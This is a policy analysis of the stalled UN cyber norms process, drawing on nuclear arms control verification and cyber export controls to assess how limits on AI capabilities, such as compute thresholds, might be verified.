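# What the stalled UN cyber norms process teaches about verifying limits on AI capabilities

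## What verifying a limit requires

Since 1998, states have negotiated at the United Nations over the military and hostile use of computer networks, such as attacks that shut down another country's power grid. The talks have produced eleven voluntary norms and, since March 2026, a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism, but no limit on a state's cyber capabilities that other states could check. People usually attribute this to the difficulty of tracing attacks, the use of the same code for peaceful and hostile purposes, or distrust between the great powers. The cyber record matters for the limits on artificial intelligence that governments and researchers now discuss, because the same three problems may stand in the way. Judging whether they will requires some understanding of what verification involves, and most practical experience with it comes from nuclear arms control.

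### Norms, binding rules and limits

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave. A binding rule creates a legal obligation, usually through a treaty. A limit is a ceiling or ban on what a party may build, hold or do, worded so that others can recognise a breach. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to a limit. A United Nations (2007) panel of government experts, with American, Russian and Chinese members, defined verification similarly. It added that states make the final judgement on compliance, even when an international body carries out the inspections.

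A treaty can be legally binding without providing a way to verify compliance. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the example of the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002, which bound the United States and Russia but had no verification provisions of its own. The two governments could still learn something about each other's progress because an older treaty with inspections, START I, remained in force. American intelligence agencies concluded that without START I they could not confidently verify Russian compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention is also binding but has no verification system.

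A limit can also be partly verifiable without being legally binding. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Wolf (2026) reported in *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits* that within a week Russia said it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. Satellites can partly check the numbers in this non-binding pledge.

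### The steps of verification

Verifying a limit requires something to count. New START limited specific weapons rather than "nuclear capability", allowing each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total, deployed or not, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, counts kilograms of uranium and plutonium. Its unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The unit is a convention, and some critics think it is two to eight times too high.

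Each party then declares what it has and where, as a baseline. Even a dishonest declaration helps, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. Baker points out that if Russia lists the missiles at every base, inspecting a single base can expose a false figure. To disprove a national total, the other side would need to know about many bases.

The next requirement is observation, which happens both from a distance and on site. From a distance, states use national technical means, their own tools for watching others without their help, such as satellites and signals intelligence. For on-site observation, New START provided for 18 inspections and two data exchanges a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* The inspectors mostly counted and measured. The hosts opened a missile's front end and draped a soft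 cover over the contents so that inspectors could count the warheads without learning the design. IAEA inspectors weigh containers, take samples, and fit seals and cameras so they don't have to recount everything at each visit.

The evidence will sometimes be ambiguous, so a verification system needs a way to settle doubts. The IAEA can ask for an explanation or repeat a measurement. In states that have accepted an agreement called an Additional Protocol, it can also visit almost any location and swab surfaces for nuclear particles. Inspectors who swabbed three suspect sites in Iran found processed uranium that the government struggled to explain. The protocol was a response to the agency's failure in Iraq. Until the early 1990s the agency concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to them.

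The last requirement is a response to breaches, which inspectors do not control. The IAEA reports serious cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, and states decide what to do. The UN panel held that verification deters cheating only if the consequences are clear and assured. Often they are not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, specifies no penalties. When the United States concluded that Russia had developed a missile in breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, it eventually responded by leaving the treaty.

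Only part of this verification machinery still works. Russia suspended its participation in New START in early 2023 and stopped sharing data, and the United States responded in kind. When the treaty expired, the two countries had no binding cap on strategic weapons for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. They still have national technical means, which allowed American officials to judge that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. IAEA inspection has held up better. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states, 137 of which had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A global sensor network also still monitors for nuclear tests and has detected all six of North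 Korea's known tests, although the treaty it was built for has never entered into force.

### Detection and breakout

Breakout time is the time a party needs to gain a decisive forbidden capability once it starts to cheat. The other parties have to detect the cheating early enough to act before that time runs out.

Suppose breakout takes 90 days and other states need 30 days to confirm a violation and respond. In the worst case, the cheating begins just after the inspectors leave, so they must return within 60 days. If better technology cuts breakout to 40 days, they must return every 10 days. If it cuts breakout below 30 days, even continuous monitoring gives other states too little time to respond.

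The IAEA reasons similarly, using "conversion time", the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. It estimates 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for the same materials in spent reactor fuel, and 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the cheater has already built and tested everything else. In an older edition of its glossary, the IAEA says detection time should roughly match conversion time. Routine inspections typically come every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so even monthly inspections are too infrequent to match the 7–10 days estimated for metal. The agency also relies on surveillance and on inspections at random times.

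New START dealt with breakout differently, by counting launchers that were not deployed toward its ceiling of 800. Otherwise, a party with a large reserve could have expanded its deployed force quickly.

### The transparency-security trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) tries to explain why states seldom agree to frequent, intrusive inspection, even if it would solve the detection problem. Arming is expensive, so two rivals should both prefer a deal that preserves the balance of power and saves money. The usual explanation for the lack of such deals is fear of secret cheating, but a state can dispel that fear by giving its rival enough access, without either having to trust the other. Coe and Vaynman argue that states resist inspection because inspectors see more than compliance. Someone who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack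 the base.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. The first state will keep to a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. W is what the state can expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons, V is what it gets if the deal collapses without them, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming or fighting. The bracket is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the new weapons appear or because monitoring catches the attempt first, with probability τ. Better monitoring raises τ. The deal therefore fails below a minimum level of transparency, which is higher when the forbidden weapon is quicker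 to acquire or more decisive.

There is also a maximum that inspections can reveal before a deal breaks down. As inspections become more revealing, the watching state learns more that would help it in a war or an arms race, and at some point it gains more by exploiting that knowledge than by honouring the deal. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum needed to verify compliance does not exceed this maximum. The problem does not arise where satellites and spies can provide that minimum from outside. Surprisingly, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat, so the explanation depends entirely on the other secrets that inspectors might learn.

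Coe and Vaynman assume that each state acts as a single bargainer and that monitoring costs almost nothing compared with arms. They also assume that monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm, though they say that a modest rate of false alarms would change little, while a high one would make deals harder to sustain. Finally, they assume that a state that succeeds in arming reveals it at once to gain leverage. This assumption fits missiles better than cyber operations, because a state that reveals a software flaw it can exploit gives its target a chance to fix it.

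There is fairly good historical evidence that states resist inspections that could expose other secrets. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in yards that spies could watch. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have required inspections, partly because Britain did not want anyone to see how little it had. In a 1932 memorandum the Admiralty admitted that some stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level". Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, whose targets included the office that protected Saddam Hussein. In the INF talks the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. The final treaty relied on narrower measures, including a sensor at a missile plant that could detect a banned missile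 without revealing the details of permitted ones.

Documents such as the Admiralty's show that officials reasoned in these terms at the time, which is stronger evidence than a good fit between theory and outcome. The theory is weaker on measurement, because we can judge whether a trade-off was "mild" or "severe" only from the negotiators' own views. In the INF case, it became mild partly because Soviet leaders changed their minds about how much their military really had to hide. Earlier scholars would have called that change domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty only because the inspections that would satisfy them are unsafe. They expect the trade-off to ease where both sides trust a third party to inspect, where remote sensing improves, or where the societies involved are open.

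### Three suspected obstacles

Attribution means establishing who carried out an act, such as a cyber operation, and which state is responsible. Without it, other states don't know whom to respond to. Nuclear verification mostly avoids this problem because warheads and reactors sit on some state's territory, and analysts can locate a test from its seismic waves. One exception is the Vela incident, a suspected test in 1979, for which the evidence is still too mixed to show whether a treaty party carried one out. Attribution should matter more for rules about conduct than for limits on holdings, since an inspector in a declared facility already knows whose facility it is.

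A dual-use technology has both hostile uses and civilian or defensive ones. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. States that want to restrain a military competition do not want to give up the civilian benefits. Dual use also makes evidence harder to interpret. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs if arranged differently, so finding a centrifuge proves little. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit from a distance than cyber weapons of similar impact, because a warship is large and does not look like anything civilian.

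Great-power distrust is the vaguest of the three. It should not prevent agreement by itself, since the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they concluded their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, relying mainly on satellites to check compliance. When distrust makes a state refuse inspectors, better inspection methods may help. But distrust can also lead a state to withhold cooperation on arms control because of another dispute, which no inspection method would resolve. Russia made its return to New START conditional on an end to American support for Ukraine, and China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts.

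### What could be counted in AI

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust repeatedly, in a process called a training run, until the model performs well at tasks such as predicting text. Compute is the computing power used to train or run models, and specialised chips supply most of it. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total FLOP measures the size of a training run. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would perform nearly 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at full speed. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

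A capability evaluation instead tests what the finished model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The result depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability, so a low score may reflect a weak model or poor elicitation.

Baker's study, written in 2023 mostly under contract to OpenAI, is an early attempt to apply the lessons of nuclear verification to AI. It found that the strongest verification system for each main type of nuclear treaty had no known major failure. That evidence is limited because few states have tried to cheat under those systems, and the IAEA's weaker earlier system missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Baker was cautiously optimistic that verifying rules on very large AI training runs would be no harder than what states had managed in the nuclear case, provided that they made two preparations.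 They would need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing users' data, and an initial, incomplete inspection system that they could strengthen quickly when the political will appeared.

Baker also listed differences between nuclear and AI verification. The supply of advanced chips is far more concentrated than that of uranium, which makes verification easier. But AI leaves no particles for inspectors to swab, and nuclear inspectors never had to judge compliance from limited access to software.

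*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is less hopeful. It argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent that would detect harmful behaviour before it happens. Research into models' inner workings has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Baker's inspectors would be checking chips, which are physical objects with a location, while the later paper concerns what a trained system will do.

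## 1998 to 2015: how a proposed treaty became eleven voluntary norms

### What Russia asked for in 1998

The UN discussion of cyber security began with a proposal that resembled nuclear arms control more closely than anything states later agreed to. In *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (Lavrov, 1998), Russia's ambassador to the UN forwarded a message from his foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, warning that "information weapons" might have effects comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. By information war, Ivanov meant one country damaging another's information resources and systems while protecting its own. He conceded that the threat might still be only potential, but wanted to prevent an arms race.

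The draft resolution attached to the letter was a request for governments' views, not a treaty. It sought their views on the military use of information technology, on how to define an "information weapon", and on whether it was advisable to develop legal regimes banning the development, production or use of particularly dangerous information weapons. A ban on development and production would have limited capabilities, but the draft, which was the most ambitious version of the idea, included no way to verify one. It also floated an international centre, whose job would have been to monitor threats to the world's networks.

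Ten weeks later the General Assembly adopted a much weaker text, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1999). It dropped the ban, the monitoring centre and the comparison with weapons of mass destruction. Instead, it invited governments to offer a "general appreciation" of the issues, to define "basic notions" such as unauthorised interference, and to say whether "international principles" would help. Neither text records who wanted which change. No state called for a vote, according to the UN disarmament office's fact sheet *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (UNODA, 2019), and resolutions on the subject followed every year.

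Russia also worried about what people read. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) describes the principles and list of threats that Russia sent to the UN in 1999. The threats included using information to undermine another state's political, economic and social system, and "unauthorized transboundary influence through information". On this view, a foreign news site could threaten a state's security even if it damaged no computers. McKune traces this outlook to the generals of FAPSI, Russia's electronic intelligence agency. One of them, Vladislav Sherstyuk, later oversaw the drafting of the information security doctrine that Russia's president approved in 2000.

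That breadth would have made any rule harder to verify. Engineers can look for the physical effect of an attack on a power grid, but finding a breach of a rule against undermining a political system would mean deciding why a government had become unpopular.

### Why the United States and its allies preferred existing law

When the UN first asked for views, the United States and Britain replied that a new treaty was unnecessary because the laws of armed conflict would already apply to cyber attacks. Akande, Coco and de Souza Dias (2022) later defended the legal premise in *Drawing the Cyber Baseline*, arguing that a general rule of international law covers every technology unless the rule itself limits its scope. The ban on attacking civilians, for example, applies whatever weapon the attacker uses, so nobody has to prove separately that it covers malicious code.

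The argument is persuasive about how states may act, but it does not address what they may build. The law on the use of force likewise does not limit how many missiles a country owns, which is why the nuclear powers negotiated separate treaties.

Western governments were also wary of a treaty because they thought "information security" could be used to justify censorship. Treaties take years to negotiate while the technology keeps changing, and nobody had an adequate way to verify one. After a 2011 conference in London, the British foreign secretary, William Hague, reported "no appetite at this stage" for new legally binding instruments.

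Russia suspected other countries of acting in self-interest. In 2012 its chief cyber negotiator, Andrey Krutskikh, complained that others were trying to "preserve their present advantages". He was talking about who runs the internet, but one could say the same about military power, since the United States had set up Cyber Command in 2009. It is hard to tell from public statements how much each reason counted, because a government that does not want a limit has an incentive to say that nobody could verify it.

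### The expert groups of 2005, 2010 and 2013

In 2003 the Assembly asked for a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small panel, drawn from selected states, that can issue a report only by consensus. The first group had members from 15 states, including the United States, Russia and China, and elected Krutskikh as chairman. It met three times without reaching consensus. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts* (2005) attributes the failure to "the complexity of the issues involved". UNODA adds that the experts had considered whether to discuss the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it. They reportedly also disagreed about how to describe the threat from states' own military use of the technology. In these accounts, the group failed because the experts could not agree on what the subject was, and the failure had little to do with tracing attackers or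 inspecting anyone.

The second group, again under Krutskikh, agreed on a report in 2010. US-Russian relations had improved, and that year the United States reversed its long-standing policy and co-sponsored Russia's annual resolution for the first time. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2010) is only 18 paragraphs long. It describes information and communications technologies (ICTs, the UN's term for computers and networks) as "neither inherently civil nor military in nature", and adds that investigators can often only infer who was behind an attack from its target or effects.

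The first text that the experts agreed on cites both dual use and attribution as reasons why networks are dangerous and why states should talk. It doesn't cite them as reasons why a limit would be unverifiable, because the experts weren't considering a limit. They recommended further dialogue on norms, confidence-building measures, exchanges of information about national laws and strategies, and help for poorer countries. Their fifth and last recommendation was to look for ways to agree on common terms and definitions, which was almost all that remained of Russia's request to define an information weapon.

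The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013), produced by the third group, stated that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, "is applicable" to the use of ICTs. This is the best-known sentence of the process, and it was what Western governments had wanted. The next paragraph confirmed that state sovereignty covers ICT activities and the infrastructure on a state's territory, a point Russia and China valued. The experts left the question of how the law applies for further study.

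They also proposed that states exchange information about their strategies, organisations and security incidents, with a qualification: "The extent of such information will be determined by the providing States." Nuclear declarations, by contrast, follow terms agreed in advance. New START specified what each side had to disclose, so an omission could itself be a breach.

### The eleven norms of 2015

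The fourth group was larger, with experts from 20 states, and reached consensus in June 2015. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) recommended eleven "voluntary, non-binding" norms, lettered (a) to (k). That December the General Assembly unanimously called on states to be guided by the report. The list has not changed since, though states in the new Global Mechanism disagree about whether to add to it (Digital Watch, *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*).

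The table groups the norms by type of request. The grouping is approximate because several norms contain more than one request.

| Type | Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain an act | (c) | Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts using ICTs |
| | (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression, while securing networks |
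| | (f) | Not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity that violates international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or otherwise impairs its service to the public |
| | (k) | Not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, and not use their own teams for malicious activity abroad |
| Cooperate | (a) | Work together on measures that make ICTs more secure and prevent harmful practices |
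| | (d) | Consider how best to share information, help each other and prosecute terrorist and criminal use |
| | (h) | Respond when a state asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure, including an attack coming from their own territory |
| Take care at home | (b) | Consider all relevant information about an incident, including the difficulty of attribution |
| | (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
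| Touch capabilities | (i) | Keep supply chains trustworthy, and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and the use of harmful hidden functions |
| | (j) | Encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, and share known remedies |

Norm (k) protects emergency response teams, the specialists who help victims contain an attack and repair the damage. It treats them roughly as the laws of war treat medics, who must not be attacked or take part in fighting.

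Only norms (i) and (j) concern what a state is able to do, and neither limits it. Norm (i) addresses the spread of malicious tools, which some governments were already trying to slow with export controls on intrusion software. A state can respect it while building as many tools as it likes for its own use. Norm (j) could in principle shrink everyone's arsenal, because attackers depend on unrepaired flaws. But a state can follow it by merely encouraging people to report flaws. A government can run an excellent public reporting scheme and still keep the most useful flaws for its intelligence agencies, and outsiders would probably learn of this only from a leak or an attack.

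The eleven norms do not mention espionage, the activity that states had carried out in computer networks for longest. They do not mention electoral interference either, although Digital Watch's online guide *UN Cyber norms* says they include restraint on both. A state that breaks into a foreign ministry's network and copies its files does not obviously violate any of the norms.

The experts also wrote that the norms "do not seek to limit or prohibit" anything that international law allows. This has led to an argument about whether calling the norms voluntary weakens the law. Norm (c) resembles an older legal idea, due diligence, under which a state must not let people use its territory to injure others. Israel's deputy attorney general said in 2020 that there had been "wisdom" in listing due diligence among the norms, since it was not yet a binding rule for cyber operations. Britain also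 rejects such an obligation. Akande and colleagues reply that a political recommendation cannot cancel an existing legal duty and may reinforce it. Their logic seems right, but a government that rejects the duty can still cite the voluntary label in its defence.

### What a breach would look like

Norm (f), on critical infrastructure, is the nearest thing in the list to a prohibition on attack. Imagine that malicious code opens the circuit breakers of a regional electricity grid and half a million people lose power. To show a breach, the victim would have to establish that

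- a cyber operation caused the power cut, and whoever ran it meant to cause damage or disruption;
- a state conducted the operation or knowingly supported it;
- the operation violated that state's obligations under international law.

The grid operator can gather much of the evidence on the first point. It has the logs and the infected machines, and it can call in the national response team or a private security firm. Evidence for the second point is mostly in the attacker's networks, or in communications that a foreign intelligence service has intercepted and is reluctant to publish. The third point is a legal judgement that technical evidence cannot settle. In wartime a strike on a power station that supplies a military base may be lawful, so the same code with the same effects could be a breach in one case and permissible in another. Even the term "critical infrastructure" has no fixed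 meaning here, because the experts left each state to decide what it considers critical and suggested that states share those decisions with one another.

The victim also gets its clearest evidence only after the power has failed. A state that breaks into a grid, leaves its code in place and waits has not yet damaged or impaired anything, and can plausibly claim to have kept to norm (f). Because the norm forbids only the attack, other governments cannot catch a breach early, as they can with a limit on missiles.

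Norm (c), which says states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful cyber acts, is easier to test in one respect, because the victim can create some of the evidence itself. The hard part is proving that the host state knew. If investigators trace an attack to servers abroad, their government can send the host government the addresses and times and ask it to act, as norm (h) envisages. After that, the host can hardly claim it didn't know. If it does nothing for six months, the victim can show the correspondence to anyone without exposing an intelligence source.

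The host can still argue that it lacks the skills to respond. The United Nations experts had accepted that developing countries might be unable to implement the measures until they acquired the capacity. The host can also say that outsiders hijacked the servers. The experts warned that the origin of an attack may not be enough to show that the state where it began was responsible, and that accusations "should be substantiated", but they did not say to whom.

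### The rival codes of conduct

While the expert groups met, Russia and China promoted their own text. It grew out of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security group they had founded with four Central Asian states in 2001. In 2009 SCO members signed an information security agreement that took up many of the threats Russia had listed a decade earlier. Two years later, Li, Churkin and colleagues (2011) submitted an "international code of conduct for information security" in *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives* to the General Assembly on behalf of China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan later joined as sponsors.

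The code was voluntary too. States that signed up would pledge not to use ICTs for hostile activities or aggression, and not to "proliferate information weapons or related technologies". The sponsors did not define an information weapon. Signatories would also help curb information that incites "terrorism, secessionism or extremism" or undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability. They would respect people's freedom to seek and share information, but only as far as national law allowed. A Western government could hardly accept this, because it would have been promising to help suppress speech that its own courts protect.

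All six states submitted a revised code in January 2015, when they had some reason to expect a warmer reception. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had disclosed the scale of American surveillance, which strengthened the complaint that the United States exploited its dominance of the internet. The sponsors replaced the reference to national law with one to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a widely accepted treaty. But McKune points out that they quoted mainly the clause that lets states restrict free expression, and left out the right to privacy. She thinks the SCO states were using the expert groups to deal with hostilities between states, while using the code to win international acceptance for their controls on information at home. This is an inference about motive, but the two texts fit it fairly well.

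The 2015 revision also dropped the pledge not to spread information weapons. In 1998 Russia had asked about banning the development, production and use of the most dangerous ones, but by 2011 the sponsors wanted only that pledge. Norm (i) of the expert group, which mentions the proliferation of malicious tools, kept more of the original arms-control idea than the sponsors' revised code did. By 2015 neither text contained a limit, so the West did not turn down a verifiable one in favour of vague norms. The sponsors consulted other governments but did not press the Assembly to adopt the code, and the expert groups of 2013 and 2015 only noted it.

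### What the 2015 consensus left out

The 2015 report contains very little of what a nuclear inspector would recognize as a verification system. The experts did not define the "malicious ICT tools and techniques" they wrote about, so there was nothing to count. They noted that a number of states were "developing ICT capabilities for military purposes", but did not ask those states to declare what they had.

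The closest the experts came to declarations was a set of voluntary confidence-building measures. States might name contact points for emergencies, publish their strategies, and share their views on threats and on which infrastructure they considered critical. This would have told other governments a good deal about a state's policies and what it wanted to defend, but almost nothing about its offensive capabilities. The experts also did not provide for inspection. They suggested that agencies working on incident response and law enforcement might exchange personnel, which could build some trust but would not give visiting staff the right to inspect restricted areas.

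The reports up to 2015 contain no sign that the experts drafted an inspection scheme and found it unworkable. The ban disappeared within weeks in 1998, before any expert group had tried to define what it would cover, and the negotiators spent much of the next 17 years on the more basic questions of whose law applied and whether speech was part of security. The problems of attribution and dual use may well have discouraged governments from designing an inspection scheme, but since nobody seriously tried, the record of these years cannot show that those problems would have defeated a serious attempt.

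The experts expected the norms to help the international community "assess the activities and intentions of States", but they created no body to make those assessments, no procedure for disputed cases, and no consequence for a breach. A government that believed a rival had violated norm (f) could respond only as it could have before 2015, by publishing its evidence, retaliating within the law, or complaining to the UN Security Council, where the rival might hold a veto.

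## From 2013: why states could not define or count cyber weapons

The UN experts of 2015 asked states to prevent the spread of malicious tools without saying which tools they meant. Export rules have to be more specific, because a company has to know whether its product needs a licence. In 2013 a group of 41 states added a definition of hacking software to their export rules, then argued about it for the next four years. Knowing how a software attack works helps explain their difficulties.

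### One flaw and its exploit

A file-sharing program used in many offices might reserve enough memory for a file name of 256 characters but not check the name's length. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, where the computer keeps the address of its next instruction. Someone who composes the overlong name carefully can make the machine run their own commands. The flaw is called a vulnerability, and the code that takes advantage of it, which might be a few hundred lines long, is called an exploit. Specialists call the flaw a zero-day as long as the program's maker doesn't know about it.

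The exploit only gets someone in. The commands they attach to it, known as the payload, determine what happens next. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its network and report the weaknesses, might attach a command that displays a harmless message. A spy would attach one that copies the company's email, and a saboteur one that wipes its disks. All of them can use the same exploit, and changing the payload may take minutes. Centrifuges are also dual-use, but engineers have to rearrange them to make bomb material.

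Suppose that two rivals agree to hold no more than 50 exploits each, and that one of them has this exploit. They first need a unit to count. Counting copies wouldn't work, because a computer can make another in less than a second. If they count distinct exploits, they have to decide whether a version rewritten for an older edition of the program is a second weapon. Neither count would measure strength, because the exploit might break into a million machines today and far fewer next month, once the program's maker has released a fix. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium is also a convention, but plutonium remains usable after others learn about it.

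The state then has to declare its holdings. If it describes each exploit well enough to identify it, the rival can protect its own machines or build the same exploit. If it declares only a number, say 43, the rival has nothing specific to check. The state could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that anyone with the file can compute but that does not reveal the file's contents. It could later prove that a particular exploit had been on its list, but not that the list was complete.

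Observation is even harder. A few programmers wrote the exploit on ordinary computers in an office, where satellites cannot see it. Inspectors on site would have to search every computer that might hold the file, including those of the intelligence agencies, and could still miss a copy on a memory stick. If they did find the exploit, they would learn how to use it, which makes the transparency-security trade-off close to its worst. Inspectors can count warheads under soft covers that hide their design, but an exploit consists only of its design. A sealed test computer might let the state demonstrate an exploit without revealing the code, but its rival is worried about the exploits that the state has not demonstrated.

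Suppose the inspectors nevertheless find a 51st exploit. The host replies that its defenders captured it from an attacker and were studying it, as competent defenders do. Nothing in the file shows whether this is true. The host can delete it while the inspectors watch, but they still won't know whether other copies exist. Restoring it from a hidden copy takes seconds, so no schedule of inspections would be frequent enough.

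To switch off a particular power grid, an attacker who has an exploit must still get into the operator's network, learn how it controls the equipment and write commands for that equipment. This can take months, and much of the work happens on the victim's machines, where the victim has some chance of noticing it.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of states, now 42, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods for which exporters need a licence. Russia is a member, but China and Israel are not. Members decide on each sale for themselves, whereas under COCOM, the Cold War body it replaced, any member could veto another's sale to the Soviet bloc.

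After the Arab uprisings of 2011, reports emerged that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments in the region. Britain and France proposed new controls, which the group adopted in 2013. Under the controls, a program counted as "intrusion software" if its makers had built or adapted it specifically to escape monitoring tools or get past a device's protections (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). It also had to either extract data or change the normal course of a program so that it runs instructions from outside. An exploit for the file-sharing program could meet this definition no matter who used it.

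The members controlled the technology for developing intrusion software and the products that create, deliver and direct it, such as the packages that the Italian firm Hacking Team sold to police and intelligence agencies. They did not control the intrusion software itself, partly because the victims of spyware carry it on their phones. Like the UN norm on malicious tools, the controls did not limit what a government could hold for itself. The definition caused trouble even though the aim was far more modest than a ceiling on arsenals.

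The dispute began in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department published its proposed rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), in the Federal Register. The department said that commercial penetration-testing products would need licences, and that potentially any exploit sent abroad would too. It offered no exception for security research. Under such a rule, a researcher in Texas who found the flaw in the file-sharing program might have needed a licence before emailing a working demonstration to the program's maker in Germany, and the flaw would have stayed open while she waited. She might have needed another licence to show the demonstration to a foreign colleague at the next desk.

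Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye also objected to the definition, because some of their defensive products attach to other programs and modify how they run, much as intrusion software does. An article in Just Security described the drafting problem as how to cover FinFisher, a commercial spyware product, without also covering information about software flaws or the automatic updaters in ordinary software.

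The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal. American negotiators failed to persuade the other 40 members to narrow the wording in December 2016, but succeeded a year later. The revised entry covers software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, whereas the old one covered anything specially designed to operate or communicate with it. The new entry excludes updates that a system's owner has authorised. The controls on technology no longer apply to people reporting a flaw or responding to an attack. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the American delegation, welcomed these changes in The Hill as substantial progress. Hinck was less sure that they had made the definition narrow enough.

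The exemptions for reporting and response depend on purpose, so the same exploit attached to the same email may or may not need a licence, according to why someone sends it. A licensing office can apply such a rule because it can question a company in its own country, read its contracts and prosecute it for lying. An inspector from a rival state would have none of those powers over an intelligence agency.

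*Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is fairly positive about the results of export controls. Governments have agreed on which surveillance tools are most dangerous and described them in technical terms. Licence applications leave a record of who is selling what to whom, and officials can refuse a sale or prosecute a company that exported without applying. It helps that the industry is concentrated. The study found 188 companies making spyware and other cyber-surveillance tools, in 31 states. The 43 states that have promised to use export controls against abuses are home to 68% of these companies.

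The gaps mostly come from what is being traded. A control based on technical wording misses a tool that falls just outside that wording. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) cites reports of companies selling digital forensics tools that needed no licence for this reason. Sellers can deliver software over the internet, and detecting an unlicensed transfer takes forensic skills that smaller states may lack. Sellers can also keep the software on a remote server and let customers use it there without downloading it. SIPRI has raised this problem for intrusion software in particular.

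The European Union tried to close some of these gaps in 2021. Its new rules defined surveillance technology partly by the harm it can do and included a catch-all clause for products on no list (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Authorities have made only limited use of the clause, according to SIPRI. Wassenaar has become harder to update because changes need consensus. *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, a study by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, reports complaints that Russia has blocked new entries since 2022.

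### The Pall Mall Process

In 2024, Britain and France started again outside Wassenaar with a smaller and friendlier group. Their Pall Mall Process covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which include spyware, hackers for hire, and the trade in flaws and exploits. By then the market was large. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries had bought such tools. Export controls had not stopped the trade, though nobody knows how much larger it would have been without them.

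*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), produced at a conference in Paris that April, is voluntary and non-binding. It defines irresponsible use of the tools rather than the tools themselves, which avoids the problem of definition that arose under Wassenaar. Use is irresponsible if it threatens security, human rights or the stability of cyberspace, lacks appropriate safeguards and oversight, or is inconsistent with international law. States that support the code agree to weigh the risk of repression before licensing an export, to consider barring irresponsible sellers from government contracts, and to set clear policies on legitimate penetration testing.

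One item concerns governments' own stocks of flaws and asks each state to define a procedure for deciding what to do about flaws that are discovered. As with the UN norm on reporting flaws, a state can comply and still keep the most useful ones secret. The process as a whole does not cover tools that governments develop themselves, so it does not restrict the most capable states' own arsenals.

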